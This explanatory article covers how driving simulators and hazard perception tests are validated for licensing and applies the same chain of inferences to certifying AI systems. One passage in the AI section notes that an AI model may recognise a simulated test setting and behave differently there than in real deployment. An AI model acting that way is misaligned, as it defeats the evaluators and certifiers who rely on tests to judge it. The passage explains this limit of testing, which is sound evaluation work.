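# Driving simulators in driver licensing and simulated road tests for certifying AI systems

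## What a simulated drive can prove and how licensing uses it

A driving simulator shows a computer-generated road and responds to the driver's steering and pedals. Researchers have long used simulators to study drowsiness, distraction and road design, and driving schools use them for lessons. A few licensing authorities have let a simulated drive count towards a novice's licence, or towards a decision on fitness to drive, meaning whether a person with a medical condition or age-related decline can drive safely enough to hold a licence. Because the score helps decide who may drive on public roads, these authorities need evidence that it reflects how a person drives there. Regulators of driverless cars need the same kind of evidence, as does anyone who wants to approve a general-purpose AI system after testing it in a simulated office or computer network.

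### The machines, and why testers want and distrust them

The simplest simulator, a desktop set, has a computer, one to three screens, a steering wheel clamped to a table and pedals on the floor. A fixed-base simulator puts the driver in a stationary car seat behind a dashboard, often with screens that wrap round to the sides. In a moving-base simulator, the cabin stands on motorised legs that tilt and shake it so that the driver feels some of the braking and cornering. The cabin can't fully reproduce these forces because it has to stay inside a hall, where it has no room to brake for sixty metres. To imitate braking, the legs tip the cabin forward so that gravity presses the driver against the belt.

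Testers want simulators because they can control what happens during the test. On a real road, no two candidates take quite the same test. Great Britain and Norway use standard routes while Swedish examiners choose their own, according to the European Commission's guidance on driving tests, but even on a standard route, a child might chase a ball into the road during only one candidate's test. A simulator can present the same child to every candidate at the same moment. It can also stage dangers that no examiner would arrange. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, gives the example of dense fog, in which very few learners ever have a lesson. SWOV also lists accurate, objective measurement as an advantage, since a learner in a car depends on what the instructor notices.

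The distrust also comes from the fact that somebody programmed everything on the screen. Simulated traffic is simpler than real traffic, and a simulated pedestrian hesitates at the kerb only if a programmer thought to include it. SWOV considers even the most advanced simulators far from perfect copies, and warns that lessons learned under conditions very unlike the road may not carry over to it. Another reason for distrust is that nobody can get hurt in a simulator. When researchers installed simulators at a Virginia licensing office in 2012, Insurance Journal (2012) quoted a man who liked how the machine handled but doubted he would trust drivers tested only on it. He thought "people would play it like a video game".

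Simulator sickness resembles motion sickness, with nausea, sweating, dizziness and sore eyes. The usual explanation is a conflict between the senses, since the driver sees the car turning while her inner ear senses that she is sitting still. It is a nuisance in a lesson but a bigger problem in a test, because a candidate who stops halfway has no score, and one who carries on may drive slowly or hold her head still to limit the nausea, which the software will record as poor driving. If older people or people with some illness drop out more often, a study of the test's accuracy underrepresents them, and the authority still needs another test for them. In a pilot by Manitoba Public Insurance, the Canadian province's public insurer, candidates first read a fact card about simulator sickness, and the insurer's *FAQ DTAP* told anyone with a condition on the card to speak to the clerk.

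### Four roles for a simulated score

A simulated score can enter a licensing system in four roles:

- credit for training hours;
- a screening test, which picks out candidates likely to fail a later test and passes nobody;
- a compulsory component, which candidates must pass in addition to the on-road test (a driving test in real traffic that an examiner scores);
- a substitute for the on-road test.

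The roles differ most in what happens when the score is wrong. A learner who gained little from simulated lessons, or who passed a screening test by mistake, still has to satisfy an examiner. A compulsory simulated component can fail people unfairly, but passing it is not enough to put a bad driver on the road. When a simulated test substitutes for the road test, the only later check is the driver's crash record.

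**Training credit** therefore needs the least proof, but authorities still disagree about it. NZTA (2024), New Zealand's transport agency, reviewed local and international research and concluded that nothing substitutes for on-road training. It found that simulators are of limited use for teaching steering and braking. It also found evidence that they can make learners over-confident and teach bad habits, such as checking the rear-view mirror too seldom. The agency accepted that trainers use simulators for particular purposes, such as helping anxious learners, but advised them to know the limits.

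Finland gives credit for simulated hours but has recently capped it. Since 1 October 2026, simulators may supply no more than half of the driving instruction in a compulsory twelve-hour course on recognising risks, which mixes theory with driving. *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 49/2026 vp* (2026), the amendment as the Finnish parliament passed it, sets this cap. *Planning to obtain a driving licence* (2026), a notice to learners from the transport agency Traficom, gives the limit as "2.5 hours". In a regulation plan, Traficom (2025) also planned to require schools using other firms' simulators to make sure the software's maker is committed to its teaching aims and keeps it up to date. This would check the supplier, but not whether learners drive any better afterwards.

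The European Union limits how much simulators can count towards the training and testing of professional lorry and bus drivers. Directive 2022/2561 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a 280-hour course with at least 20 hours of driving, of which up to eight may take place on special terrain or a "top-of-the-range simulator". The accelerated 140-hour course has ten hours of driving, of which up to four may be done this way. Countries may instead qualify drivers by examination alone, in which case an optional test on special terrain or a simulator can shorten the 90-minute driving test by up to 30 minutes. These rules still apply, because the EU's 2025 driving licence directive amends only the 2022 directive's article on minimum ages. The passages that grant simulator time set no standard for the machine beyond "top-of-the-range".

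SWOV reports that learners in the Netherlands who began on a simulator were slightly more likely to pass the driving test. It is unknown whether they crashed less afterwards.

**Screening** ranks next in how much proof it needs, because a wrong result can delay a capable candidate and perhaps add a fee. Manitoba's pilot shows how an authority can test a simulator before using it to screen candidates. Candidates took the simulated assessment on the day of their on-road exam. The insurer withheld the results from everyone, including the examiner, and they had no effect on the licence. Withholding them matters because an examiner who has seen a bad simulator score may mark the drive more harshly, which would make the two results agree more than they otherwise would.

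The best-known **compulsory component** is Great Britain's hazard perception test, a screen test in which candidates respond as early as possible to developing dangers in traffic clips, without steering or braking. A driving simulator could also test hazard perception. The European Union's 2025 licence directive, which member states must apply from 26 November 2029, lists reacting to hazardous situations among the skills in the car test. Examiners cannot create hazards on demand, so the directive has candidates show this skill only if a hazard arises, and offers simulators as the alternative. The directive also requires at least 25 minutes of driving on the road, not counting vehicle checks and special manoeuvres. *An assessment of the potential use of driving simulators* (van Opstal, 2023), a Delft master's thesis based on literature, a questionnaire and interviews, reached a similar split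 between simulator and road for the Dutch car test. It found little knowledge of how well simulators assess most of the required skills, and saw the most promise in hazard perception.

### Can a simulator replace the road test?

No published rule now in force clearly allows a simulator to replace the on-road test for an ordinary novice car licence, though two places come close.

The Dominican Republic appears to have used simulators in place of the practical driving exam for some years and then stopped. On paper, applicants always had to drive. *Resolución NT Núm. 004-2019* (2019), from the national transport institute, Intrant, cites a law that provides for practical tests on a closed circuit and on open roads. In October 2021 Intrant reopened its main licence office with a new system of electronic simulators, as En Segundos' *Si una licencia de conducir quieres sacar* (2021) reported. ZOL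 FM's *El Intrant elimina el uso de simuladores y restablece examen práctico* reports that a senior official, Otniel Salcedo, later announced that practical exams were coming back for everyone, and that the simulators were "anulados" (cancelled) and would be kept only as a teaching aid. It presents the change as a road safety measure. Since the practical exam had to be brought back, the simulator had presumably replaced it for at least some applicants.

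The other case is the Mexican state of Guanajuato. Gobierno de Guanajuato's *Licencia automovilista y motociclista A Y D* (2023) tells applicants to bring a vehicle for the practical exam, and says that offices with a driving simulator will carry out the practical assessment "con el apoyo" (with the support) of that device. Gobierno de Guanajuato's *Permiso para conducir automovilista y motociclista A y D* (2023) has much the same rule for minors. "Support" could mean that the simulated drive comes before a real one or that it replaces it.

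Elsewhere the idea has not been put into practice. The 2012 Virginia project raised the possibility of letting applicants choose between a simulator and a car, but it used the simulators only to gather research data, and the on-road test remained compulsory. In *Novice driver preparation*, Genschow, Sturzbecher and Willmes-Lenz (2014) compared licensing in 44 countries and classed driving simulation as a form of teaching, alongside theory classes and accompanied driving. The forms of testing they listed were the knowledge test, the traffic perception test, learner assessments and the driving test. Simulator tests of fitness to drive have a separate history. Sweden relied on one for drivers with visual field loss and later withdrew it.

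### What counts as proof

Five properties come up whenever an authority asks whether a simulated score is any good.

| Property | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistent a test's scores are across items, occasions or scorers | A learner drives the same simulated route on Tuesday and Thursday and gets about the same score |
| Concurrent validity | Agreement between test scores and something known at the same time, such as driving experience or an on-road result | Learners who do badly in the simulator in the morning mostly fail with an examiner that afternoon |
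| Predictive validity | Agreement between test scores and later outcomes, such as crashes | Low scorers have more crashes in the two years after the test |
| Relative validity | Differences that show up on the road show up in the simulator too, in the same direction | Drivers slow down for a sharp bend in both, but by less in the simulator |
| Absolute validity | The simulator and the road give the same numbers | Drivers take that bend at 45 km/h in both |

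Reliability comes first because it limits how closely a simulated drive can agree with any other test. The European Commission's guidance notes that an unreliable test penalises some candidates and passes others at random. In classical test theory, the correlation between two tests cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a simulator had a reliability of 0.8 and an on-road test had a reliability of 0.5 (invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1), the correlation could average at most about 0.63, even if both tests measured exactly the same skill. A modest correlation may therefore be due to inconsistency in the road test, so an authority that validates a simulator against its own road test should know how consistent that test is.

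Relative validity is enough for much research. If everyone drives 8 km/h faster in a simulator because the screen gives a weak sense of speed, a researcher can still compare tired drivers with rested ones, because both groups' speeds rise by the same amount. But a licensing authority that failed anyone who exceeded the limit in the simulator would fail people who keep to it on the road. A pass mark therefore needs either absolute validity or a separate calibration that shows which simulator score corresponds to acceptable driving in traffic.

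Predictive validity is the kind of validity the public would most like to see, and the hardest to show. Kinnear, in *Transforming the Practical Driving Test in Great Britain*, judges a driving test by whether it delivers safer drivers into the licensed population. But crashes are rare. If 5 in 100 new drivers crash in their first year, a study that follows 400 of them will see about 20 crashes, and a split of 13 among the low scorers and 7 among the high scorers could easily be luck. Candidates who fail do not get a licence, so the crash figures leave out the drivers who did worst on the test. On-road tests have not easily met this standard either. The Commission's undated guidance says that no studies were available on how well driving tests separate future safe drivers from unsafe ones. A simulator therefore does not have to outperform a perfect test, but the road test's weak record is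 not evidence in favour of the simulator.

### Kane's chain

Michael Kane, an American theorist of educational and professional testing, supplied a useful way to order these properties. From the early 1990s, he argued that a test's validity depends on how its scores are used, and that defending a particular use takes a chain of inferences, each with its own evidence.

The first inference is from observed behaviour to a score. A simulator that deducts points whenever a wheel crosses the centre line will penalise a candidate who crosses it to give a cyclist plenty of room. The evidence for this inference concerns the scoring rules and whether expert drivers would agree with them.

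The second inference is from the score to performance on similar tasks. The licensing authority wants to use a candidate's performance at six simulated junctions on one morning to judge how they would handle simulated junctions in general, on any morning. The evidence for this inference is the reliability of scores across scenarios and occasions.

The third is extrapolation, the step from performance in the test to performance in the real setting. Concurrent, predictive, relative and absolute validity all bear on this step, as do the simplified traffic and the absence of danger.

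The fourth goes from real-world skill to a decision. Somebody has to set the pass mark and weigh the risk of licensing a bad driver against that of refusing a good one. They also have to consider how the test affects training. According to the Commission's guidance, subjects missing from the test tend to disappear from training, so an authority that moved its test onto a simulator should expect learners to practise for the simulator.

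Strong evidence for one inference doesn't support the others. A simulator tends to provide strong evidence for the first two, because it records every movement and repeats every scenario, but weak evidence for extrapolation. An on-road test needs little extrapolation because the candidate is already driving in traffic, but the examiner sees only one short sample, in conditions no other candidate will face. Much of the disagreement over simulators is between people who defend the early inferences and people who attack the later ones. Kane's approach also explains why the same simulator can be good enough for Finnish training hours but not for a licence. Training credit relies only slightly on extrapolation, because a later test decides whether the candidate gets a licence, whereas a simulated test that replaces the road test relies on it entirely.

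### The same chain for AI systems

Certifying an AI system for deployment means declaring, based on evidence, that it may be used for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A government agency, an outside assessor, or a developer following someone else's rules may make the declaration. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on. For an ADS, the stated conditions are its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is designed to drive. Simulation is already part of the evidence, and the 2026 UN rules on driverless vehicles cover it.

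Kane's chain also applies to AI systems, because it covers any case where someone observes behaviour in one setting to make a decision about another. For example, the developer of an AI agent that will pay a company's invoices might build a mock company with invented suppliers and run the agent through 200 invoices, a few of them fraudulent. A grading program marks each payment right or wrong, though it may mark a sensible refusal as a failure (behaviour to score). The developer then infers from the 200 results how the agent would handle other invoices of the same kind (score to similar tasks), and how it would perform in a real company, with real money, muddled records and suppliers who argue back (extrapolation). Finally, someone decides whether an error rate of, say, 1 in 200 is acceptable, and how much the agent may pay without asking (decision).

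Extrapolation has a complication here that is milder in driver licensing. Learners know that the examiner is watching, and some drive better during the test than they do afterwards. An AI model may be able to tell a mock company from a real one, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently in the two. Adding more test invoices will not show whether it does, because they provide more evidence only for the second inference.

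## Great Britain's hazard perception test

Since November 2002, learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass a hazard perception test as part of the theory test, which comes before the on-road test. It is a non-interactive simulation of driving, because the candidate only presses a button, which does not change the traffic clip. The score can therefore measure how early a candidate noticed a cyclist, but not whether she would have slowed down for him.

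### From the laboratory to the test centre

Psychologists timed people's responses to traffic hazards long before any licensing authority used such a test. *The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) traces the idea to 1969, when a researcher named Currie staged potential collisions with model cars. People with accidents on their record were slower to spot the collisions than people without, although the two groups did not differ in simple reaction time. In 1974 Pelz and Krupat showed students cine film of real roads in a non-interactive simulator, and the students with good driving records noticed danger sooner. By the early 1990s Frank McKenna and J. L. Crick at Reading University were using video. Experienced drivers scored higher than novices on their test, and experts scored higher still. A case study in REF, the UK's assessment of university research, reports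 that McKenna's team presented its findings to the people who would have to adopt them. The test then became part of the licensing system.

The attraction was that it might do something about new drivers' accidents. TRL, the Transport Research Laboratory, had surveyed some 7,000 novices over their first three years and found that, for young drivers, the effect of experience on accidents was about four times the effect of age. Nobody can make a 17-year-old mature faster, but an instructor might be able to teach some of what drivers learn in those years. Grayson and Sexton, who wrote their report for TRL, looked for a skill that met four criteria:

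- testers can measure it objectively and reliably;
- it improves with driving experience;
- training can improve it;
- people who have more of it have fewer accidents.

The third criterion reflects the test's purpose, which Grayson and Sexton explain was mainly to get learners to train and only secondarily to keep poor performers off the road. They thought nothing would motivate learners more than having to pass a test to get a licence. The authority was therefore assuming that the score reflects something that matters on the road, and that preparing for the test improves that as well as the score.

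### Scoring a clip

The Reading researchers had averaged each person's response times. That doesn't suit a public test, because a hazard that takes six seconds to develop counts for more in the average than one that takes two. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which developed the first licensing versions under contract to TRL, used a scoring window instead. The window opens when a driver could first respond to the hazard and closes once the hazard is obvious. The software divides it into five equal parts. A first press in the earliest part earns 5 points, in the next part 4, and so on down to 1. A press outside the window earns nothing. NFER's windows lasted between one and seven seconds, so each part lasted between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds.

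In one of TRL's clips, a cyclist on a suburban street with traffic calming comes out of a side road, disappears behind a van and then emerges into the path of an oncoming vehicle. An alert driver sees him before the van hides him. TRL plotted when everyone in its trial pressed the key and found a cluster about 26 seconds into the clip. The researchers checked on the video that the cyclist was the cause, and noted the moment he first came into view as the earliest point at which anyone could respond. Learners averaged 1.85 points out of 5, drivers with less than two years' experience 2.06, and drivers with more than ten years' experience 2.50. Even on this clip, which TRL picked as an illustration, the most experienced group averaged only half marks and scored just 0.65 points more than learners.

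Without a limit, a candidate could score by pressing constantly, so NFER allowed at most 8 presses in a clip with one hazard and 15 in a clip with several. Anyone who exceeded the limit scored zero, even if some presses were well timed. The current software checks for patterns of frequent pressing and can disqualify the candidate, as Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) report in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. The scoring window can also penalise very observant drivers, who score nothing if they press before it opens and do not press again.

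A late press is also hard to interpret. Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues list several possible causes in *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*. The driver may have looked in the wrong place, failed to predict what would happen, or seen the danger early and judged that she could easily handle it. They suggest that the last of these may explain why police drivers in earlier experiments spent more time than ordinary drivers looking at possible sources of danger but did not report more hazards. In an alternative format, the clip stops just as the hazard begins and the driver chooses what happens next from four options. This version separated low-risk from high-risk fire engine drivers, which the button-press version had failed to do.

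### A reliable test with no link to accidents

NFER wrote 96 scenarios, filmed them from the bonnet of a car and assembled the best into four forms of the test. Each form had 13 clips with 20 or 22 scored hazards. A total of 1,057 learners and new drivers took one of the forms in 1995. Reliability, measured here by how consistently people scored across hazards, ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. That is high for a test of performance and satisfied the first criterion.

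For the second criterion, NFER compared these candidates with 172 experienced drivers. On three of the forms the experienced drivers scored between 6 and 10 points higher, out of a maximum of 100 or 110. On the fourth they scored 1.4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nobody found out why the fourth form differed. Some hazards that had separated the two groups in another form did not separate them in this one. An authority that validated only one form and assumed the others were equivalent would have missed the problem.

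The fourth criterion, the link with accidents, was far harder to meet. NFER surveyed 1,092 drivers, half of whom had taken the hazard perception test, about their first year on the road. The test-takers' scores predicted the near misses they reported, but not their accidents. TRL then ran 24 statistical models on whole-test scores, and hazard perception made no significant contribution in any of them. In a hazard-by-hazard analysis, the hazards that best separated experienced from inexperienced drivers tended, if anything, to be worse at separating drivers with accidents from drivers without.

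A joint study by TRL and the University of Surrey also found no link between scores and accidents, although scores agreed with drivers' observed speeds on the road and with experts' judgements of their ability. Among the least experienced drivers, those who had been in an accident scored almost two points higher than those who had not, perhaps because the accident had made them more watchful. Grayson and Sexton concluded that the test was "reliably measuring something", but that what it measured did not seem to predict accidents.

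NFER's result shows a problem with validating a test by comparing novices with experts. Experienced drivers have fewer accidents, and they scored higher on three of the forms, but the scores did not distinguish drivers who had had accidents from those who had not. Drivers learn many things over ten years, and a test can measure one of them without measuring what keeps them safe.

### Choosing better clips

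TRL started again in 1997. It suspected that NFER's clips covered too many kinds of situation and did not always require scanning and anticipation. Three experts independently reviewed the clips and agreed on 13 in which the scene was uncluttered, a driver could anticipate the danger by looking ahead or to the side, and quick reactions alone were not enough. About 200 drivers took a test made from these clips. Experienced drivers, who averaged 0.06 accidents a year, scored much higher than novices, who averaged 0.31. Drivers with scores near the bottom had an estimated 2.4 times the accident rate of those with scores near the top, but the sample was small and this difference was not statistically significant.

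TRL then filmed new clips on the same principles, staging many of the hazards with trained drivers, and tried them on about 450 learners, novices and experienced drivers. Of the 65 possible hazards, 38 distinguished at least the experienced drivers from the learners and novices. TRL used these to build two new forms of the test, X and Y, with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.84.

Again, the scores did not quite predict reported accidents after the analysts accounted for age and mileage. Grayson and Sexton reasonably suggest that hazard perception improves with age and mileage, so a model that already includes both leaves little for the test score to explain. Even so, when the government went ahead, TRL had not shown a significant link between scores on its own clips and accidents. For the fourth criterion, it relied on earlier research with other tests.

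The third criterion was easier to meet. TRL recruited 861 learners at ten theory test centres, and 520 completed the trial, taking form X or Y in February 1999 and the other form about two months later. In between, one group had an hour of hazard perception training, a second had three hours, and a control group had none. The trainers froze videos and asked the class what might happen next. After adjusting for the control group's small improvement, one hour of training raised scores by about 3 points and three hours raised them by about 11.

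| Group | Form X | Form Y |
|---|---|---|
| Learners in the development trial | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Drivers with under 2 years' experience | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Drivers with over 10 years' experience | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Learners in the training trial, before three hours' training | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| Learners in the training trial, after three hours' training | 39.8 | 38.9 |

The trial was not strictly randomised, because test-centre staff allocated the learners to groups and TRL moved some who missed their sessions, but an 11-point gain is too large for that to explain. After three hours of classroom training, learners scored slightly higher than drivers with more than ten years' experience. Nobody would expect that training to cut their accident rate to the experienced drivers' level. Either hazard perception accounts for only part of what makes experienced drivers safe, or some of the gain came from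 learning how to do the test.

For the launch, the Driving Standards Agency filmed over 650 clips and tested about 390 of them on 12,000 people, divided equally between learners, recently qualified drivers and experienced drivers. It put the clips that distinguished all three groups into 20 equivalent forms of the test, then tried each form on about 150 learners. This was a much more thorough check than NFER's four forms had received, and having 20 forms made candidates who retook the test less likely to see the same clips.

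### What happened to accidents after 2002

Cohort II, a large government study of new drivers, had been recruiting for a year when Great Britain introduced the hazard perception test, so the researchers could compare new drivers who had taken it with those who had not. Under the plan Wells and Baughan describe in *Cohort study of learner and novice drivers II*, TRL would contact 8,000 driving test candidates every three months from November 2001 to May 2005, 112,000 in all, and ask how they had learned to drive. Those who passed would get further questionnaires after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months.

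The summary of the Department for Transport's *Cohort II* gives an initial sample of 42,851 learners, about 38% of the number TRL had planned to contact. The new-driver surveys covered over 10,000 people at six months but fewer than 2,000 at three years. Some of the learners had failed the on-road test, and some late recruits may not have reached the three-year point before the study ended, but people who stopped replying probably account for much of the fall. Those who kept replying may well be more careful drivers than those who stopped.

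Kroll and colleagues' main result was an 11.3% fall in accidents on the road, excluding those in low-speed manoeuvres. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, starts at 0.3% and, if it is about symmetrical, ends a little over 20%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that accidents fell, but it leaves the size of the fall very uncertain. Mark Horswill, a psychologist who studies hazard perception, converted the result into 1,076 fewer injury collisions a year and a saving of nearly £90 million. If the true effect were 0.3%, the same arithmetic would give about 29 fewer injury collisions and a saving of about £2.4 million.

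Leaving out low-speed manoeuvres is sensible, because early anticipation does little to prevent accidents such as reversing into a bollard. But it means the 11.3% applies to only some of new drivers' accidents.

The date decided who took the test, so the result was not randomised. A randomised trial would have used a lottery to decide which learners took the test, and both groups would have driven through the same winters, on the same roads and under the same policing. In Cohort II the groups learned to drive at different times, so anything else that changed between those times could have affected their accidents. Analysts can adjust for age or mileage, but not for things they haven't measured. The Department for Transport warned that the associations in the study were not necessarily causal. TRL researchers Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010) were later less cautious, writing in *How can we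 produce safer new drivers?* that the introduction of hazard perception training in Britain "has led to substantial reductions" in some types of collision.

In their 2025 report, Helman and colleagues describe the British test as one of only two hazard perception tests in real-world use that, to their knowledge, researchers have independently evaluated. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Grayson and Sexton, who helped build the test, were also two of the Cohort II report's five authors. Their involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but an evaluation by people with no part in building the test would carry more weight.

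### The Australian evidence

The other test Helman and colleagues had in mind is in New South Wales. Boufous and three co-authors (2011) compared young drivers' attempts at the hazard perception test and the on-road test with their risk of crashing. Helman and colleagues cite the study as large-scale evidence that people who do better on the hazard perception test crash less.

This evidence differs in kind from the 11.3% in Britain. A link between individual scores and crashes shows that the test ranks drivers usefully, but introducing such a test might still prevent no crashes if everybody eventually passes and learns little. A fall in accidents after a test is introduced suggests that the policy worked, but it could have worked by making everyone train, even if the scores ranked nobody correctly. An authority that wants to turn people away based on a score needs evidence that scores are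 linked to crashes, while a fall in accidents is enough for one that mainly wants learners to train, as Britain did.

Victoria's test differs from the British one. The version that Grayson and Sexton describe had 12 items, each with a seven-second clip. Candidates touched the screen when they would start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or pulling into a gap, and sometimes the right answer was not to touch it. McKenna and Horswill found that close following, overtaking and gap acceptance were largely separate skills from hazard perception as British researchers measured it, so results from Victoria may not apply to Britain. Before the test was launched, a trial in Geelong with more than 3,000 participants found that drivers who had not had accidents scored better than those who had. The accidents happened before the drivers took the test, so they could have affected the scores.

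NFER's test was reliable but had no detectable link with accidents. The Victorian test had low reliability, partly because it was so short and partly because some items drew answers that were inconsistent with the rest. Later crash records nevertheless showed that its scores helped to predict which novices would be in fatal and serious-injury crashes.

Queensland came closest to overcoming the lack of crash records for people who fail. Candidates there who failed the hazard perception test could keep driving for another year, but not in the dark or with passengers their own age. SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* reports that, despite these restrictions, their crash risk that year was 25% higher than that of candidates who had passed. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they drive, but this is still some of the most direct evidence that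 a low score indicates a higher crash risk. Queensland has since revised the test and moved it to the end of the learner stage, before the first provisional licence, according to the Monash University Accident Research Centre. The move should encourage people to train before they drive alone, but researchers can't repeat the comparison because candidates who fail no longer drive alone.

Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, endorses hazard perception testing after a literature review. But in *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*, it lists the relationship between test performance and real-world safety among the subjects that need more work.

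### What extra training achieved

Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) tested hazard perception training in *Driver2020*, a randomised British trial. They recruited 16,214 learners aged 17 to 24 and assigned each to one of three offers or to a control group that got nothing. One offer was three online hazard perception modules of about 35 minutes each. Learners were free to ignore the offer, because the government wanted to know what a voluntary scheme would achieve.

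Only 412 people, 11% of those offered the training, completed even one module, according to the project's summary by Helman and Weekley (2024), also titled *Driver2020*. In the first year after passing the driving test, the 769 people in the training group who supplied full data reported collisions at almost the same rate as the 925 in the control group.

We can learn little from this about whether the training works. The researchers had planned for 2,036 people in each group, enough to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall in the number of drivers with a collision, but the pandemic closed test centres and many learners did not pass in time. Even with groups of the planned size, low take-up would have hidden most of any effect. Suppose that three in ten of the people analysed had done some training, a rough estimate from the survey, and that it halved their collisions. The whole group's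 collisions would then have fallen by only 15%, less than the planned trial could reliably detect.

Driver2020 measured the effect of extra training, not the effect of the hazard perception test itself, because everyone in the control group also had to pass the test and most had presumably practised for it.

Too few drivers had done the training for Weekley and colleagues to analyse collisions, so they compared the trained drivers with similar drivers from the control group on other measures. The trained drivers needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, against 1.37 for the matched drivers. They also reported less speeding in their first three months, averaging 11.4 against 14.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (all the time). By the second half of the year, the difference had gone (17.7 against 17.4). The trained drivers had chosen to do the training, so they may have been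 keener or more careful to begin with, and matching can only partly correct for that.

There is some encouraging evidence that such training carries over to the road. Horswill, Hill and colleagues found in *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving* that everyday driving improved after a six-week course that used more than a hundred clips of real crashes.

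### Computer-generated clips

By 2015 the original films were starting to look dated, so the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which had taken over the test, began replacing them with computer-generated imagery (CGI). This let it put modern cars into old scenes and create new hazards, such as e-bikes, without new filming. The original clips had been through the trials described above, but nobody checked the new ones against any of the four criteria until 2025, after candidates had been passing or failing on them for about ten years.

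Helman and colleagues eventually carried out the check for the DVSA on a modest scale. They showed 16 CGI clips with 18 hazards to 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years and to 73 learners, most of whom had never driven on a road. They scored each hazard as the percentage of the scoring window left when the person pressed, instead of from 0 to 5 points. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3, a statistically significant difference. Similar shares of experienced drivers and learners pressed within the window (86% and 84%), so the experienced drivers scored higher mainly because they pressed earlier.

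Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner only about 60% of the time. The groups' average scores differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread), compared with 1.2 or more on TRL's forms X and Y. Part of the drop arises because TRL built X and Y from hazards that had separated the same people in the same trial, which exaggerated the earlier gap. The scoring also differed. But the clips may also have become less effective at distinguishing the groups, or learners may have become better prepared.

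Learners scored higher than experienced drivers on two hazards, averaging 44.6 against 31.8 on one and 69.9 against 64.3 on the other. Helman and colleagues could not describe the clips in detail because the DVSA uses them in the live test. The first shows an unusual combination of things, and they speculate that learners recognised it from practice material. The second shows an everyday event, and they have no explanation for the result. With 18 hazards and fewer than 200 people, one small reversal could easily be chance, but the first gap is harder to dismiss. The rule that TRL followed when it built forms X and Y would have excluded both hazards. Helman and colleagues recommend checking all future clips in the same way.

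Three hazards also appeared in both the original film and a CGI copy, and people scored higher on the film versions. Three clips are far too few to establish that CGI copies are harder, but if they are, the same pass mark is harder to reach than it was when the test used film.

### Age, practice and what a score now means

The experienced drivers in the 2025 study were 42.0 years old on average and the learners 22.9, so it is hard to say that driving experience caused the difference in their scores. Reaction speed is unlikely to explain it, since reactions slow with age, which would have favoured the learners. But people in their forties may be more cautious, concentrate harder in a test or count more things as hazards, and they have spent many more years in traffic as passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. A comparison with 40-year-old learners, or with 28-year-olds who had been driving for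 ten years, would help to separate age from experience.

The 2025 study's comparison was also an easy one, between people who had hardly driven and people who had driven for decades. It is much harder to tell an 18-year-old who is ready for a licence from one who isn't. The pass mark has to make that distinction, which the study did not examine.

Practice makes the scores even harder to interpret. In 2008, the Cohort II researchers found that 96% of candidates had used materials to prepare for the hazard perception test. Most people who passed their driving test before the hazard perception test was introduced have never practised for it. When learners are compared with these older drivers, the learners' practice therefore offsets some of the older drivers' advantage in experience. This may explain why, in a 2013 study by Crundall and colleagues, experienced motorcyclists without advanced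 training responded later than novices.

Helman and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing experienced drivers who had passed before 2003 with those who had passed since. They found no significant difference, but the groups were small. The earlier group had also been driving for longer, which could have cancelled out any benefit the later group got from practice.

The policy was meant to encourage practice, so it would be odd to treat practice as cheating, but its value depends on what people learn. A learner who practises looking for pedestrians' feet on the far side of a parked van gains a skill she can use on the road. Another may learn how early is too early to press, how often he can press without being penalised, and that an ice-cream van in a clip usually means a hazard. Both will score higher, and the score doesn't show which kind of learning produced it. Helman and colleagues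 count better performance after training as one sign that a hazard perception test is valid, but both learners would show that improvement.

Secrecy gives some protection. The DVSA does not release its live clips, and participants in the 2025 study had to leave their phones face down. But candidates can learn the conventions that all the clips share without having seen a particular clip.

Tracking candidates after they start driving could show whether high scorers still crash less now that nearly everyone practises. Helman and colleagues recommend surveying candidates about their collisions and comparing the answers with their test scores. They estimate that such a study typically needs thousands of drivers and at least 6 to 12 months. It would also have to rely on drivers' own accounts, because researchers cannot identify individual drivers in Britain's official casualty data.

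## Ohio's virtual driving test and other screening before the road test

Ohio's virtual driving test had applicants steer and brake through traffic on a computer just before their road test, whereas candidates in the British test only press a button. The state wanted to use it for screening, because if a simulator could identify applicants who would fail, examiners would not have to ride with them. Ohio's Bureau of Motor Vehicles gives about 490,000 car road tests a year, and applicants fail about 30% of them. Some crash during the test with the examiner in the car.

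### The 2015 law and the desktop simulator

The project began with House Bill 53, a 2015 transport bill. As introduced, it would have let the state's Director of Public Safety require every first-time applicant to drive a simulator before the road test (Ferguson, Aninao and Abrams, *Bill Analysis H.B. 53*). The bill passed that March and provided money for simulated assessments (Winston, Kandadai and Hill, 2019, *Ohio Portable Driver Simulator System Pilot*). But the provision of the Ohio Revised Code on what applicants must demonstrate, as amended by the bill, still called for a manoeuvrability test and a road test in a real vehicle, and did not mention a simulator. The director could set the format of the tests, which may have left some room to turn applicants away because of a simulated drive, but nothing in the provision expressly allowed this.

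The simulator was a desktop unit with one monitor and off-the-shelf controls. Applicants took the test without help from staff. They watched a short video, practised on an empty course, completed a brief check that they could follow instructions, and then drove a route of seven or eight minutes. The session took 13 minutes on average, within the 15 the state had allowed. To look left or right for traffic, applicants pressed a button on the steering wheel. An applicant who always turns her head at real junctions could still lose credit by forgetting the button.

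Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia chose the traffic situations from crash records. In a federal survey of crash causes, they found that five scenarios made up 37% of serious crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19:

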